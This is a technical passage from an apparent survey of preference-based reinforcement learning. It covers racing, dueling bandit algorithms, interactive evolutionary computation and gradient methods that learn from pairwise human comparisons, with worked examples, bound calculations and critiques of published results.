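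Their Theorem 7 promises a much shorter race. It states that the race finds the best policies with probability at least 1 − δ, and that a policy whose closest contest has margin Δ needs at most

(1 / (4Δ²)) × ln(2K²n_max/δ)

runs. With a margin of 0.2 this comes to 88 runs. But after 88 runs the half-width is about 0.28, so an observed share of 70% gives an interval from 0.42 to 0.98. The race can't stop there.

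The constant of 1/4 appears in both the preprint and the journal article. Busa-Fekete and colleagues say it follows from a simple calculation, but they don't show the steps. The formula for the half-width gives a constant of 1/2 if the half-width only has to match the margin. To guarantee that the interval excludes one half, the constant must be 2, eight times the printed value, and their proof works with that change.

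The corrected bound of 700 runs is above the maximum of 300, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this example. Raising the maximum widens the intervals slightly, which raises the bound, and the two are equal at about 750 runs per policy, or 7,500 for one generation of ten.

The mistake affects how long the race may take but not the contests it settles, because there is at least a 95% probability that all the intervals are right throughout the race. If the race finishes before the maximum, its selection is as reliable as Busa-Fekete and colleagues claim.

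### A run is not a judgment

These totals count runs, but a person's effort depends on the number of duels. The race estimates a win probability by comparing every run of one policy with every run of the other, so n runs per policy require n² duels. At 300 runs per policy, each pair requires 90,000 duels, and the 45 pairs together require about four million.

This is sensible if a program does the judging, because each comparison then takes almost no effort compared with a run. A human judge needs fewer comparisons, so one can compare the first run of A with the first run of B, the second with the second, and so on. This takes only n comparisons per pair of policies and gives the same Hoeffding guarantee. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that the n² results depend on only 2n independent runs, so using all of them doesn't make the estimate improve faster as n grows.

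The extra duels add some precision that the Hoeffding bound doesn't capture. With 100 runs of each policy, there are 10,000 possible duels. If the two policies are evenly matched and the judge never errs, the resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 150 separate pairs of runs. The extra duels therefore save about 50 runs of each policy, but few people would agree to judge 10,000 duels for that. The gain is larger if the judge makes random errors, because repeated comparisons average them out.

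Separate pairs also let both runs of a duel start from the same state. If every run is compared with every other, this is possible only when all the runs share one starting state.

Even with separate pairs, comparing ten policies over 300 rounds takes up to 13,500 duels. At ten seconds per duel, judging that many would take more than 37 hours for a single generation.

Accepting more mistakes can reduce this. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel found that demanding less confidence sped up learning in the car problem, because high confidence wasn't needed early on. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspect that the search can repair a bad selection in the next generation. They suggest relaxing the guarantee, or accepting policies nearly as good as the best.

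Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed both versions of the problem, assuming that the win probabilities are consistent with one another. For nearly best items, they found an algorithm that needs at most a constant multiple of the smallest possible number of comparisons. Their algorithm for exactly the best k comes within a logarithmic factor of the worst-case minimum. The problem also arises outside robotics, for example when someone wants only the top few language models on a public leaderboard (Goldberger, 2026). But these guarantees assume a fixed list of options. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also analysed only a single generation, and left open whether the whole search converges on a good policy.

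### Racing with and without numbers

Comparisons discard information, so a race that uses them should need more runs than one that uses the returns. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested this on artificial data. The goal of each race was to find the best five of ten random quantities, with at most 300 samples of each and δ = 0.05. The researchers repeated every test 1,000 times and chose distributions for which ranking by mean and ranking by win probability give the same order.

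The preference-based race used fewer samples than the value-based one and in most cases was at least as accurate. Busa-Fekete and colleagues attribute this to the statistic used to estimate the win probability, which can vary less than an average.

A simpler explanation is the design of the tests. In the first test the quantities followed bell curves, which have no upper or lower limit, but the value-based race requires a known range of possible values. Busa-Fekete and colleagues gave it a range of 8, and its intervals grow in proportion to that range. Even after 300 samples, the intervals extend by more than 1 on each side. In the hardest version all the means lie within 0.5 of each other, so the value-based race could not have separated them. Comparisons don't require a range, which is an advantage when nobody knows how large a return can be, but this doesn't show that they carry more information.

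In the second test, each quantity was a coin flip, 0 or 1, plus a small fixed bonus. The option with the larger bonus wins when the two coins agree or when only its own coin shows 1, so it wins 75% of the time, whether its bonus is larger by 0.3 or by 0.001. Both differences are therefore equally easy to detect with the preference-based race, but the smaller one is nearly impossible to detect with a race on means. In a real search, a difference of 0.001 might not be worth finding.

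Busa-Fekete and colleagues sped up both races by keeping the tightest bounds found so far and relaxing the correction to δ as policies received verdicts. The value-based race gained more because it stops sampling a policy entirely once that policy has a verdict.

### Simulated cancer patients

To test a whole search, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used the simulated cancer trials of Zhao and colleagues. A policy sets a monthly dose between 0 and 1 based on the patient's tumour size and level of toxicity. A dose above 0.5 tends to shrink the tumour but raises toxicity, and toxicity also builds up faster when the tumour is large. The monthly risk of death rises steeply with the sum of tumour size and toxicity, from about 13% when both are 1 to 63% when both are 2.

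A program compared two six-month treatments by a fixed rule, with no doctor involved. A treatment is better if its patient lives and the other's dies, and the two are incomparable if both patients die. If both live, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good as the other on both final tumour size and worst toxicity.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared preference-based evolution with the value-based version, the action-ranking method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, and SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the future reward of each action. Random and constant doses served as baselines. Busa-Fekete and colleagues gave each learning method 10,000 training runs, tested the resulting policy on 300 new virtual patients, and repeated the whole process 100 times.

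No other method beat preference-based evolution on all three of tumour size, toxicity and death rate. Up to about 4,000 training runs, the two preference-based methods also kept more patients alive than the methods that learned from rewards. But SARSA learned fastest, and its total reward was as good as any other method's. The action-ranking method had the lowest reward of the learning methods.

Fewer than one patient in five survived under any method, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues repeated the test with a less deadly version of the disease. This time the preference-based methods had the highest survival rate. Yet their total reward was no better than with random or constant doses, so the researchers concluded that the reward doesn't reflect the real objective.

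That conclusion is fair but applies only to this particular reward. The reward gives 15 points for every month without a tumour and subtracts 60 for a death, so four tumour-free months offset one death. The program that compared treatments always put survival first. Each method did well on the objective it received, and a different reward might have removed the difference in their results. The experiment shows how easily a plausible reward can conflict with what a doctor wants, but it doesn't show that comparisons teach the same objective better than numerical rewards do.

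Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, in *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, their workshop paper of 2013, had reported death rates from an earlier version of the experiment, with 5,000 training runs and noisy observations of the patient:

| Method | Deaths, 6-month treatment | Deaths, 12-month treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based evolution | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| Action ranking | 25.9% | 69.5% |
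| Value-based evolution | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| SARSA | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Random dose | 35.5% | 78.5% |

Preference-based evolution clearly did best over six months. Over twelve months, it was only about one point better than the value-based version and slightly worse than action ranking. The death rates have no error margins and aren't comparable with the 2014 results, where far more patients died within six months.

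### A race that settled almost nothing

The settings of the 2014 experiment suggest that the formal guarantee played little part in its success. The experiment used seven policies per generation and a δ of 0.2, and the maximum number of runs started at 3 and never went above 100. At 100 runs the half-width is about 0.23, so the race could decide between two policies only if one won more than about 73% of the time.

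In the deadlier test, such a result was almost impossible. A policy can win a duel only if its own patient survives, and if both patients die, each policy gets half a point. If no policy keeps more than a fifth of its patients alive, none can have a win probability above 60%. The race would then run to its maximum in every generation without settling any pair, and 10,000 runs would be enough for about 26 generations.

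Ranking by settled wins would leave all seven policies tied at zero. Since the search found good treatments, the program presumably ordered the policies by their estimates, as Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's program does when a race ends early. If so, rough estimates were enough to guide the search.

Ties caused much of the trouble, and dropping them is a simple remedy. In the earlier example, where the judge prefers A in 6% of duels and B in 2%, counting each tie as half a win gives A a margin of only 0.02. The half-width for one pair at δ = 0.05 takes 4,612 duels to shrink to that margin. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining duels, a margin of 0.25. The half-width reaches that margin after 30 duels with a winner, which takes about 375 duels in total. Dropping the ties never changes which policy is ahead.

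An interval that accounts for the variance of the results would also be tighter here, because half points vary very little. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel used such an interval for returns. Busa-Fekete and colleagues wanted to use one for comparisons but found that incomparable runs make the variance hard to estimate. The interval would not help with close contests without ties, because their variance is nearly as large as possible.

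### When a person does the selecting

People did the selection step by hand long before anyone raced policies using comparisons. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that drew a small branching figure and several mutated offspring. The user picked one offspring, which became the parent of the next set. In 1991 the artist and programmer Karl Sims used the same idea to breed abstract images. Researchers call this approach interactive evolutionary computation.

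The user sees the whole population and chooses favourites, which is much faster than judging one pair at a time. Picking the best three of seven ranks 12 pairs, since each of the three is placed above each of the other four. This method gives no confidence intervals, and the user usually sees each candidate only once. Seeing a candidate once is enough for pictures, because the same parameters always produce the same picture. A robot's run depends partly on chance, so a user who picks from single runs may keep a policy that did well by luck.

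Human fatigue limits how far such a search can go. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, treats it as the field's main problem. Takagi put the practical limit at roughly 10 to 20 generations of about 10 to 20 candidates each, while an ordinary evolutionary search may run for hundreds of generations. This is a rule of thumb for how long people are willing to continue, and it doesn't measure how much worse their choices become along the way.

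Recorded behaviour is more tiring to judge than pictures. A user can take in a screen of images at a glance but has to watch runs one after another and remember the earlier ones. Watching seven 20-second runs once in each of ten generations takes 23 minutes. If each policy needed 30 runs to average out chance variation, the same search would take almost 12 hours.

Some designers ask for less precise answers, such as a rating on a five-point scale instead of a hundred-point one. Others divide the work between people. On the website Picbreeder, which Jimmy Secretan and colleagues presented in 2008, a visitor could continue from an image someone else had bred, so one person didn't have to make all the selections in a long line of descent. This suits a site where visitors are free to like different things, but people judging robots that have to cross a maze need to agree on what counts as better,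 or each new judge may undo the selections of the one before.

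## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Comparing every pair of policies the same number of times uses many comparisons on pairs whose order is already clear. Racing avoids some of these by dropping clear losers early. A dueling bandit algorithm uses all the earlier answers to choose the next pair.

The name "dueling bandits" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In the classic bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly picks one of several machines, sees what it pays, and has to balance trying unfamiliar machines against playing the best one found so far. In the dueling version, which Yue and Joachims studied in 2009, the gambler picks two machines and learns only which did better. In policy search, each machine is a policy. The standard theory assumes that every pair has a fixed win probability and that the duels are independent.

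### The cost of showing a bad policy

Suppose three policies have these chances of winning, with the row policy against the column policy:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 80% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% |
| C | 20% | 30% | – |

A beats B by a margin of 0.1 and C by 0.3, so it is the Condorcet winner. In their survey of dueling bandits, Busa-Fekete and colleagues define the regret of a duel from these margins. Average regret is the mean of A's margins over the two policies shown, weak regret is the smaller margin, and strong regret is the larger.

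| Duel | Average regret | Weak regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A against C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Average regret makes sense when both runs have consequences, for example when two real patients receive the two treatments. Weak regret suits a website that recommends two films, because the visitor can watch the better one and ignore the other.

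If the runs take place in a simulator, the aim is to identify the best policy at the end, with a chosen reliability, in as few duels as possible. Neither measure fits this aim, because a simulated duel between two bad policies harms nobody and takes as much of the judge's time as any other duel.

The two aims lead to different behaviour once the search has a clear favourite, A. An algorithm for minimising regret duels A against itself, since that is the only duel with no average regret. This duel gives no information, so in practice the algorithm uses A and stops asking people for comparisons. An algorithm for identification ends the search at that point.

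If the total number of duels, T, is known in advance, an algorithm for identification can also keep regret low. It first picks the policy it identifies as best, with an error probability of at most 1/T, and then uses that policy for the remaining duels. A wrong pick adds at most 1 to the regret in each of at most T duels, so the chance of a wrong pick adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

### One algorithm on three policies

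Relative upper confidence bound, or RUCB, which Zoghi and colleagues published in 2014, doesn't need to know T. It gives each policy the benefit of the doubt, as follows:

1. For each policy and each rival, calculate an upper bound on the policy's chance of winning. This is its share of wins so far plus √(0.51 ln t / n), where t is the total number of duels and n the number between these two. With no duels yet, the bound is 1.
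2. List as candidates the policies whose upper bounds against all rivals are at least one half. Pick one at random as the champion.
3. Choose as its opponent the policy with the highest upper bound against it. The champion's bound against itself counts as one half.
4. Run the duel, record the answer and go back to step 1.

The survey's formula for the third step swaps the two policies, so it would choose the opponent that the champion seems most able to beat. The formula also prevents the champion from dueling itself, and without such duels the average regret keeps growing in proportion to time.

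Suppose each pair has fought 20 duels and the results match the true win probabilities exactly. With t = 60, the added term is 0.32, and the upper bounds are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

All three policies are still candidates. If the algorithm picks C as champion, its opponent is A, which has the highest bound against it. If C loses twice, it has 4 wins in 22 duels against A, and its bound falls to 0.49, so it is no longer a candidate. The next champion is then A or B and the opponent is the other one, so the algorithm now compares the pair still in doubt.

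But C can return, because the added term grows with ln t. After about 80 duels in total, C's bound against A is above one half again. This protects the search from discarding a good policy after a few unlucky runs.

If the observed shares stay near their true values, both rivals' bounds against A fall below one half after about 350 duels. About 300 of these are between A and B, 33 between A and C, and 20 between B and C. A is then the only candidate, and the algorithm starts pairing it with itself. As t grows, the algorithm occasionally tries B and C again, but less and less often. After 10,000 duels, it has compared A with B about 470 times and with C about 52 times, and the total average regret is about 37. Choosing among the three pairs at random would give about 1,333. After a million duels, RUCB's total is about 56.

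For identification, one could stop as soon as both rivals' bounds are below one half. But to guarantee a particular reliability, the intervals have to be wider because, as in the preference-based race, the algorithm checks them many times.

### What the guarantees require

The published regret bounds depend on how orderly the win probabilities are. The following table, from the survey's results, leaves out constant factors. K is the number of policies, and Δ is the best policy's smallest margin.

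| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Conditions on the win probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filtering | (K/Δ) log T | A full ranking, strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality |
| Beat the Mean | γ⁷ (K/Δ) log T | A full ranking, with relaxed transitivity and the triangle inequality for comparisons involving the best policy |
| RUCB | K² + K log T | A Condorcet winner |
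| MergeRUCB | K log T | A Condorcet winner, and limits on duplicate and uninformative policies |
| RMED | K log T | A Condorcet winner |

Suppose A ranks above B and B above C. Strong stochastic transitivity means that A's margin over C is at least as large as the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. The triangle inequality means that A's margin over C is at most the sum of those two margins. The example satisfies both conditions, since 0.3 is at least 0.2 and equals 0.1 + 0.2. Both also hold whenever each policy has a fixed score and the Bradley-Terry model turns differences in those scores into win probabilities.

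But if A beat C only 55% of the time, its margin of 0.05 would be smaller than B's margin of 0.2, which breaks strong transitivity. The relaxed version allows this by multiplying A's margin by a factor γ, which must be at least 4 here. The guarantee for Beat the Mean still holds, but it is of little practical use because γ⁷ is then at least 16,384.

RUCB doesn't need preferences to form a consistent ranking. It needs only a Condorcet winner, a policy that beats each of the others in more than half of their comparisons. But its regret bound includes a term proportional to K², where K is the number of policies, and K² is a million for 1,000 policies. MergeRUCB avoids this term by comparing policies within small groups and merging the survivors, while RMED's regret matches the best possible constant in the long run. None of these bounds applies to three policies where A beats B, B beats C and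 C beats A, because there is no Condorcet winner.

Under strong transitivity, an algorithm that keeps the winner of each contest and discards the loser finds a nearly best policy with a number of duels proportional to K, while ranking all the policies can take a number proportional to K². An algorithm can avoid assuming transitivity by looking for a Borda winner. Each duel pits a policy against a random rival, and the policy's wins serve as the rewards of an ordinary bandit. Finding a nearly best policy this way also takes a number of duels proportional to K.

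### A million policies for ten states

Even a number of duels proportional to K is impractical for most sequential tasks. The earlier task with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in a given state. They form about 550 billion pairs. Showing every policy once would take 524,288 duels, or about 1,456 hours at ten seconds each. If the robot's action in a state can also depend on which of 10 steps it is at, the number of policies rises to 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

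The bandit formulation wastes information here because it treats the policies as unrelated. A duel involving one policy doesn't change the algorithm's estimate for another, even if the two differ only in one corner of the maze. One way to use what policies share is to learn a common score that covers every policy, and the other is to compare actions in one state at a time.

### Learning one score for all policies

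The methods that learn a common score all estimate a utility, so they are not reward-free, even when their titles or introductions suggest that they are.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Sui and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each action in each state has a fixed utility, and that a run's utility is the sum of these over its steps. With ten states and four actions, there are only 40 utilities to estimate. Suppose two runs differ only at one junction, where the first turns left three times and right once, and the second turns left once and right three times. If the judge prefers the first run, this is evidence for turning left at that junction. The answer therefore affects the estimates for every policy that passes through the junction.

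The algorithm keeps one probability distribution over the utilities and another over how actions change the state. Each round goes like this:

1. Draw a random sample from both distributions and calculate the policy that would be best if the sample were true.
2. Repeat this with a fresh sample to get a second policy.
3. Run both policies and ask the judge which run is better.
4. Update the two distributions.

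Early on, the samples differ widely, so the duels compare very different policies. As the answers accumulate, the samples become more alike and exploration declines on its own.

Novoseller and colleagues proved that the regret per step eventually goes to zero, which they believe was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. To prove it, they assumed that a run's utility is a sum over its steps. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't indicate how many duels a person would have to judge.

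*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) relaxes that assumption. The score is a weighted sum of known features of the whole run, such as the number of circles the robot drove. The algorithm estimates the weights by fitting a logistic curve to the judge's answers. Its total regret over T duels grows in proportion to √T, so four times as many duels halve the average regret. The regret bound depends on the number of states and features but not on the number of policies.

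This method looks for the policy with the highest average score. It defines the chance that one policy beats another as the logistic function of the difference between their average scores, so the policy with the highest average is also favored against every other. For the reasons given earlier, this chance generally differs from how often a single run of one policy beats a single run of the other. The features must also be chosen in advance, and they might not include a judge's reasons for preferring one policy.

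The remaining obstacle is computation. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Dueling RL* algorithm as infeasible to run because its search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper's own method returns to random sampling but aims only to find the best policy by the end. It forms its first estimates from stored comparisons, which may come from a mediocre judge. It then repeatedly draws two policies, has a person compare their runs and updates the estimates.

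Two numbers describe the judge in this method. One measures how consistently the judge picks the run that seems better to them, and the other measures how well they know what makes a run better. The method therefore treats carelessness separately from having the wrong standard. Agnihotri and colleagues criticise the usual reward-model pipeline as vulnerable to reward hacking, but their algorithm also keeps a probability distribution over a reward model.

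For a fixed stored collection, their bound on the shortfall of the final policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K now stands for the number of new duels. It also shrinks exponentially with the number of stored comparisons, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of states. This independence seems unlikely to hold in general. For example, 200 stored comparisons of 20-step runs contain at most 8,000 combinations of state and step. A problem with 1,000 states has 20,000 such combinations, so the data can't show what happens in most of them.

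The method did better than dueling posterior sampling and *Dueling RL* in simulations of a swimmer in a river and of the weak car in a valley. But *Dueling RL* was at a disadvantage because it received none of the stored comparisons.

### Are comparisons less informative than rewards?

A duel gives one bit of information, while a numerical reward can be any number, so one might expect learning from duels to be much slower. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, argue that in the long run it need not be. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and that the true reward function belongs to a known class. Their algorithm, GINOP, fits a reward function to the answers and then chooses the pair with the highest value of

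estimated reward of x + estimated reward of y + uncertainty about the gap between x and y

Suppose A, B and C have estimated rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0. The uncertainty is 0.2 for the gap between A and B, 1.5 for A and C, and 1.4 for B and C. Adding each pair's estimated rewards and uncertainty gives 4.1 for A and B, 4.5 for A and C, and 4.3 for B and C, so the algorithm compares A with C. Pairing A with itself gives 4.0, because the gap is zero and has no uncertainty.

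The logistic curve levels off, so a gap of 11 points produces almost the same answers as a gap of 10. Older bounds on regret multiply the main term by a constant that depends on the flattest part of the curve. If rewards range from −5 to 5, that constant is about 22,000.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that this constant can be removed from the main term. As the search improves, it compares good options with other good options. The logistic curve is steepest when two options are nearly equal, so a small difference in reward then has its greatest effect on the answers. For rewards that are a weighted sum of d features, the regret is on the order of d√T, the same as with direct rewards.

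The constant of 22,000, κ, still appears in a second term, of the order of κd³. With 10 features, and ignoring logarithms and other constants, this term is the larger one until T is about 1.2 trillion. The claim that duels are as efficient as rewards is therefore about how regret grows in the very long run. The simulations are more encouraging for ordinary use. Over 2,000 rounds with 30 options, GINOP had less regret than most of its rivals and about as much as one that also avoids the large constant. But the simulated answers followed the assumed model, and a real judge's answers may not.

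### Comparing the first action

The other way to avoid dealing with the million policies individually doesn't need a utility. A maze with 10 states and 4 actions has 6 pairs of actions per state, or 60 pairs in total.

Fürnkranz and colleagues train their preference model, described earlier, on such pairs, with the same policy continuing after each first action. Their policy iteration method compares several runs for every sampled state and pair of actions, then uses a sign test to check whether one action wins too often for luck to be a likely explanation. If two equally good actions were compared 10 times, a particular one would win at least 9 times only about 1% of the time. Only pairs with a clear winner become training examples. The trained model becomes the new policy, and the process starts again.

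Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole and on the car in the valley, with between 3 and 17 actions. They compared it with an older version that learns from a state only if one action is clearly better than all the others. In the pole task, the older version could use 59% of states with 3 actions but only 27% with 9. The version with pairs could use 74% with 3 actions and 78% with 9, because two actions can differ clearly even when neither is the best. It also succeeded more often when there were many actions. The preferences in these tests were derived from numerical rewards, with no people involved.

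They also tried comparing only two random actions in each state. This required more simulated steps, because running five actions once each yields ten pairs, while testing ten pairs separately takes 20 runs. But the results were about the same for a given number of preferences, which is the more relevant measure when people are the judges. So one doesn't have to test every action in a state before moving to another.

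The method needs a simulator or some other way to return the agent to the same state, which is impossible with a real patient. Which action wins the comparison also depends on the policy the agent follows afterward. Suppose turning right leads a robot to the target only if it then drives straight on. If the current policy always turns back, turning right looks useless, and the judge correctly prefers another action. Later rounds may fix this, but they aren't guaranteed to.

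### Working backwards from the last step

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, avoid this problem by starting at the end. For a robot that acts for 10 steps, their algorithm works as follows:

1. For every state the robot can be in at the last step, compare the four actions until one is clearly better than the rest.
2. Fix those choices and go back one step.
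3. Compare the actions there, always continuing with the choices already fixed.
4. Repeat until the first step is settled.

The right turn now gets a fair test, because the algorithm has already learned to drive straight on afterwards. A version of RUCB chooses the pairs from 4 actions instead of a million policies. A separate exploration rule, which uses no feedback, steers the robot towards places it has seldom visited so that it reaches each state often enough.

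Ten steps with 10 states each make 100 small bandit problems, or 600 pairs of actions. The algorithm stores only the results of duels between actions and doesn't estimate a reward or a model of the environment, so it is reward-free in the strict sense. Xu and colleagues proposed an earlier algorithm of this kind in 2020, but it builds a model of the environment and requires stricter conditions on the preferences.

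Single-run duels can still favour the action with the lower average, so Zhang and colleagues have the judge compare the averages of two batches of runs, much like the bundles described earlier. Suppose one action gives 10 points 10% of the time and 0.9 points otherwise, while the other always gives 1 point. The first action has the higher average but wins only 10% of single-run duels. With 7 runs in each batch, it wins whenever at least one of its runs gets 10 points, which happens 52% of the time. With 20 runs, it wins 88% of the time. With large enough batches, the action with the highest expected return becomes the Condorcet winner.

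A person judging two batches of 20 has to watch 40 runs and decide whether, say, two spectacular successes outweigh 18 slightly disappointing results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that moderate batches should not be much harder to assess than single runs. They assume in their analysis that the judge always identifies the batch with the better average, and they don't test this on people.

Their bound on the number of runs is proportional to

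H³ M S A³ log(1/δ) / (Δ × p)²

where H is the number of steps, M the batch size, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the accepted chance of error. Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats another in a comparison of batches. To find p, take the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state, and use the lowest of these values.

The bound is called instance-dependent because Δ and p describe the particular task. If the best actions win easily and every state is easy to reach, the search can stop early. If two actions are equally good, the search never stops unless someone sets a margin below which the difference doesn't matter.

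For 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions, batches of 7, a margin of 0.2, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 1.3 billion runs. The judge answers at most one question per 14 runs, so there could be up to about 96 million questions. This is an upper limit with an unspecified constant, and a real search might need far fewer, but the limit does not support using the algorithm with a human judge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not significantly harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, but their claim is about how the number of runs grows with the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use millions of runs because no one has to watch them.

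The backward method also assumes that one deterministic policy is best from every state at every step. This assumption can fail if the judge cares about the robot's earlier path.

### Preferences that change from one episode to the next

*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) drops the assumption that the judge's preferences stay the same. In its setting, a website shows a visitor two items and records which one the visitor chooses. The pair shown also affects what the visitor sees or wants next. The win probabilities may change arbitrarily between episodes, as if an adversary had set them in advance. They may also be cyclic, so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

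Since there may be no Condorcet winner, Tsuchiya and colleagues use Borda scores, which always exist. At each state, the algorithm occasionally shows two randomly chosen items. One such comparison gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of every item's Borda score in that state. The rest of the time, the algorithm chooses pairs with low estimated regret, both now and later in the episode.

With known rules for moving between states, the best achievable regret is of the order of

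(H³ S K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where K is the number of items and T the number of episodes. To halve the average regret, the search needs eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when regret grows with √T. If the pair had no effect on the next state, the bound would be lower by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 2 for an episode of 8 steps. This is because a random pair may now also lead to a worse state, so exploration costs more than one bad choice.

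This doesn't require an underlying utility, but the algorithm still turns the answers into a number for each action and plans with those numbers. It also relies on judgments of the items themselves, which is reasonable for two films but less so for two turns in a maze.

This algorithm and the backward one are also limited because they keep separate records for each state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings may never see exactly the same state twice. Zhang and Ying's later paper, *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), therefore replaces comparisons of actions with comparisons of slightly altered policies.

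## Changing a policy's parameters in the direction people prefer

An evolution strategy ranks several candidates before each update to the search. A search can also compare just two policies, the current one and a copy with slightly different parameters. If people prefer the copy, the change was probably an improvement, so the search moves the parameters in that direction and tries another change.

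### Moving towards a copy that wins

Suppose that raising one of the maze robot's weights slightly produces a copy that wins 60% of its duels against the current policy, and that lowering it by the same amount produces a copy that wins 40%. If an algorithm tries both changes equally often and moves the weight only when the copy wins, it raises the weight 60 times for every 40 times it lowers it. The weight therefore drifts upwards even though no single duel is reliable.

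When a policy has several parameters, each copy differs from it in all of them at once, in a random direction. On average, the policy then moves in the direction that increases its chance of winning fastest. This direction is the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter.

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, built an algorithm called dueling bandit gradient descent on this idea. They wanted to improve search engines, where the parameters are the weights that score documents and the judges are the users. The engine mixes the results from the current and the altered weights into one list, and the user's clicks show which results they prefer. One round goes like this:

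1. Pick a random direction and make a copy of the policy a fixed distance away in that direction (the trial step).
2. Compare the policy with its copy.
3. If the copy wins, move the policy towards it by a second distance (the update step). If the copy loses, leave the policy alone.
4. If a step leads outside the allowed range of parameters, use the nearest allowed setting.

For T duels, Yue and Joachims set

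trial step = √(2Rd / 13L) / T^(1/4)

update step = R / √T

Here d is the number of parameters, R is the radius of a ball containing all allowed settings, and L is the fastest rate at which the win probability can change with the parameters. With d = 3, R = 1, L = 0.25 and 10,000 duels, the copy is 0.136 away from the current policy, but if the copy wins, the policy moves only 0.01 toward it. The trial step has to be long enough for a judge to notice a difference, and the updates are short so that lucky wins cancel out.

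Regret here is the best policy's margin over the current policy plus its margin over the copy, added up over all the duels. Its expected total is at most

2λ × T^(3/4) × √(26RdL)

where λ approaches 1 as the number of duels grows. Average regret therefore shrinks with the fourth root of T, and halving it takes 16 times as many duels.

The bound is too loose to be useful for the number of duels that people could judge. If the judge in the example follows the logistic curve and quality changes by at most one point per unit of distance, the bound after 10,000 duels is 0.93 per duel, which is more than the regret of 0.76 that the worst possible policies would have. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 62 million duels.

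The proof also needs strong assumptions. Each policy must have a fixed, hidden quality, and a smooth, symmetric link function must turn differences in quality into win probabilities. Quality must also be strictly concave in the parameters, which means that the setting halfway between two others always has a higher quality than the average of their qualities. Quality then has only one peak, so a search that keeps going uphill can't get stuck on a lower one. However, quality is generally not concave in the parameters of a neural network.

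Yue and Joachims tested the algorithm on five artificial problems with 50 parameters and simulated judges. With the best trial step for each problem, average regret was between 0.30 and 0.76, compared with about 1 for a random setting. They also simulated a search engine with 367 weights, using real queries and documents. After 10 million comparisons, its rankings scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a standard method that learns from labels on individual documents scored 0.612. A busy search engine can collect millions of comparisons from its users' ordinary searches, but people who have to watch robots cannot supply that many.

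The policy's weights keep moving even near the best setting, because a slightly worse copy still wins almost half of its comparisons and each win changes the weights. *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (2019) describes the weights as oscillating towards an optimum.

### From votes to a slope

Dueling bandit gradient descent moves the same distance whether the copy is slightly better or much better. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* also estimates how much better it is. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm only tests points and never calculates a derivative. Its policy gradient method, ZPG, repeats these steps:

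1. Pick a random direction v of length 1 and move the parameters a distance s along it to make the altered copy.
2. Run both policies N times to get N pairs of runs.
3. Show each pair to M people and record the share p who prefer the copy's run.
4. Turn each share into a difference in return, using the inverse of the link function.
5. Average the differences, divide by s, and use the result to update the parameters.

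The division by s comes from the definition of a slope. If a small step changes the expected return by some amount, then

change in expected return ≈ s × slope in direction v

With the logistic link, a run that is better by x points gets a share p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) of the votes. Solving for x gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. The full estimate is therefore

gradient ≈ (d / s) × (average log-odds over the N pairs) × v

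The factor d, the number of parameters, is needed because each trial measures the slope in only one direction. Suppose the true gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Changing only the first weight gives a slope of 3, and changing only the second gives a slope of 1. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (3, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (1.5, 0.5). This is half the true gradient, so the algorithm must multiply it by 2. With random directions and d parameters, the same calculation gives a factor of d.

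Now suppose 100 people vote on one pair of runs and the step is 0.1:

| Votes for the copy | Estimated difference in return | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 65 | 0.62 | 6.2 |

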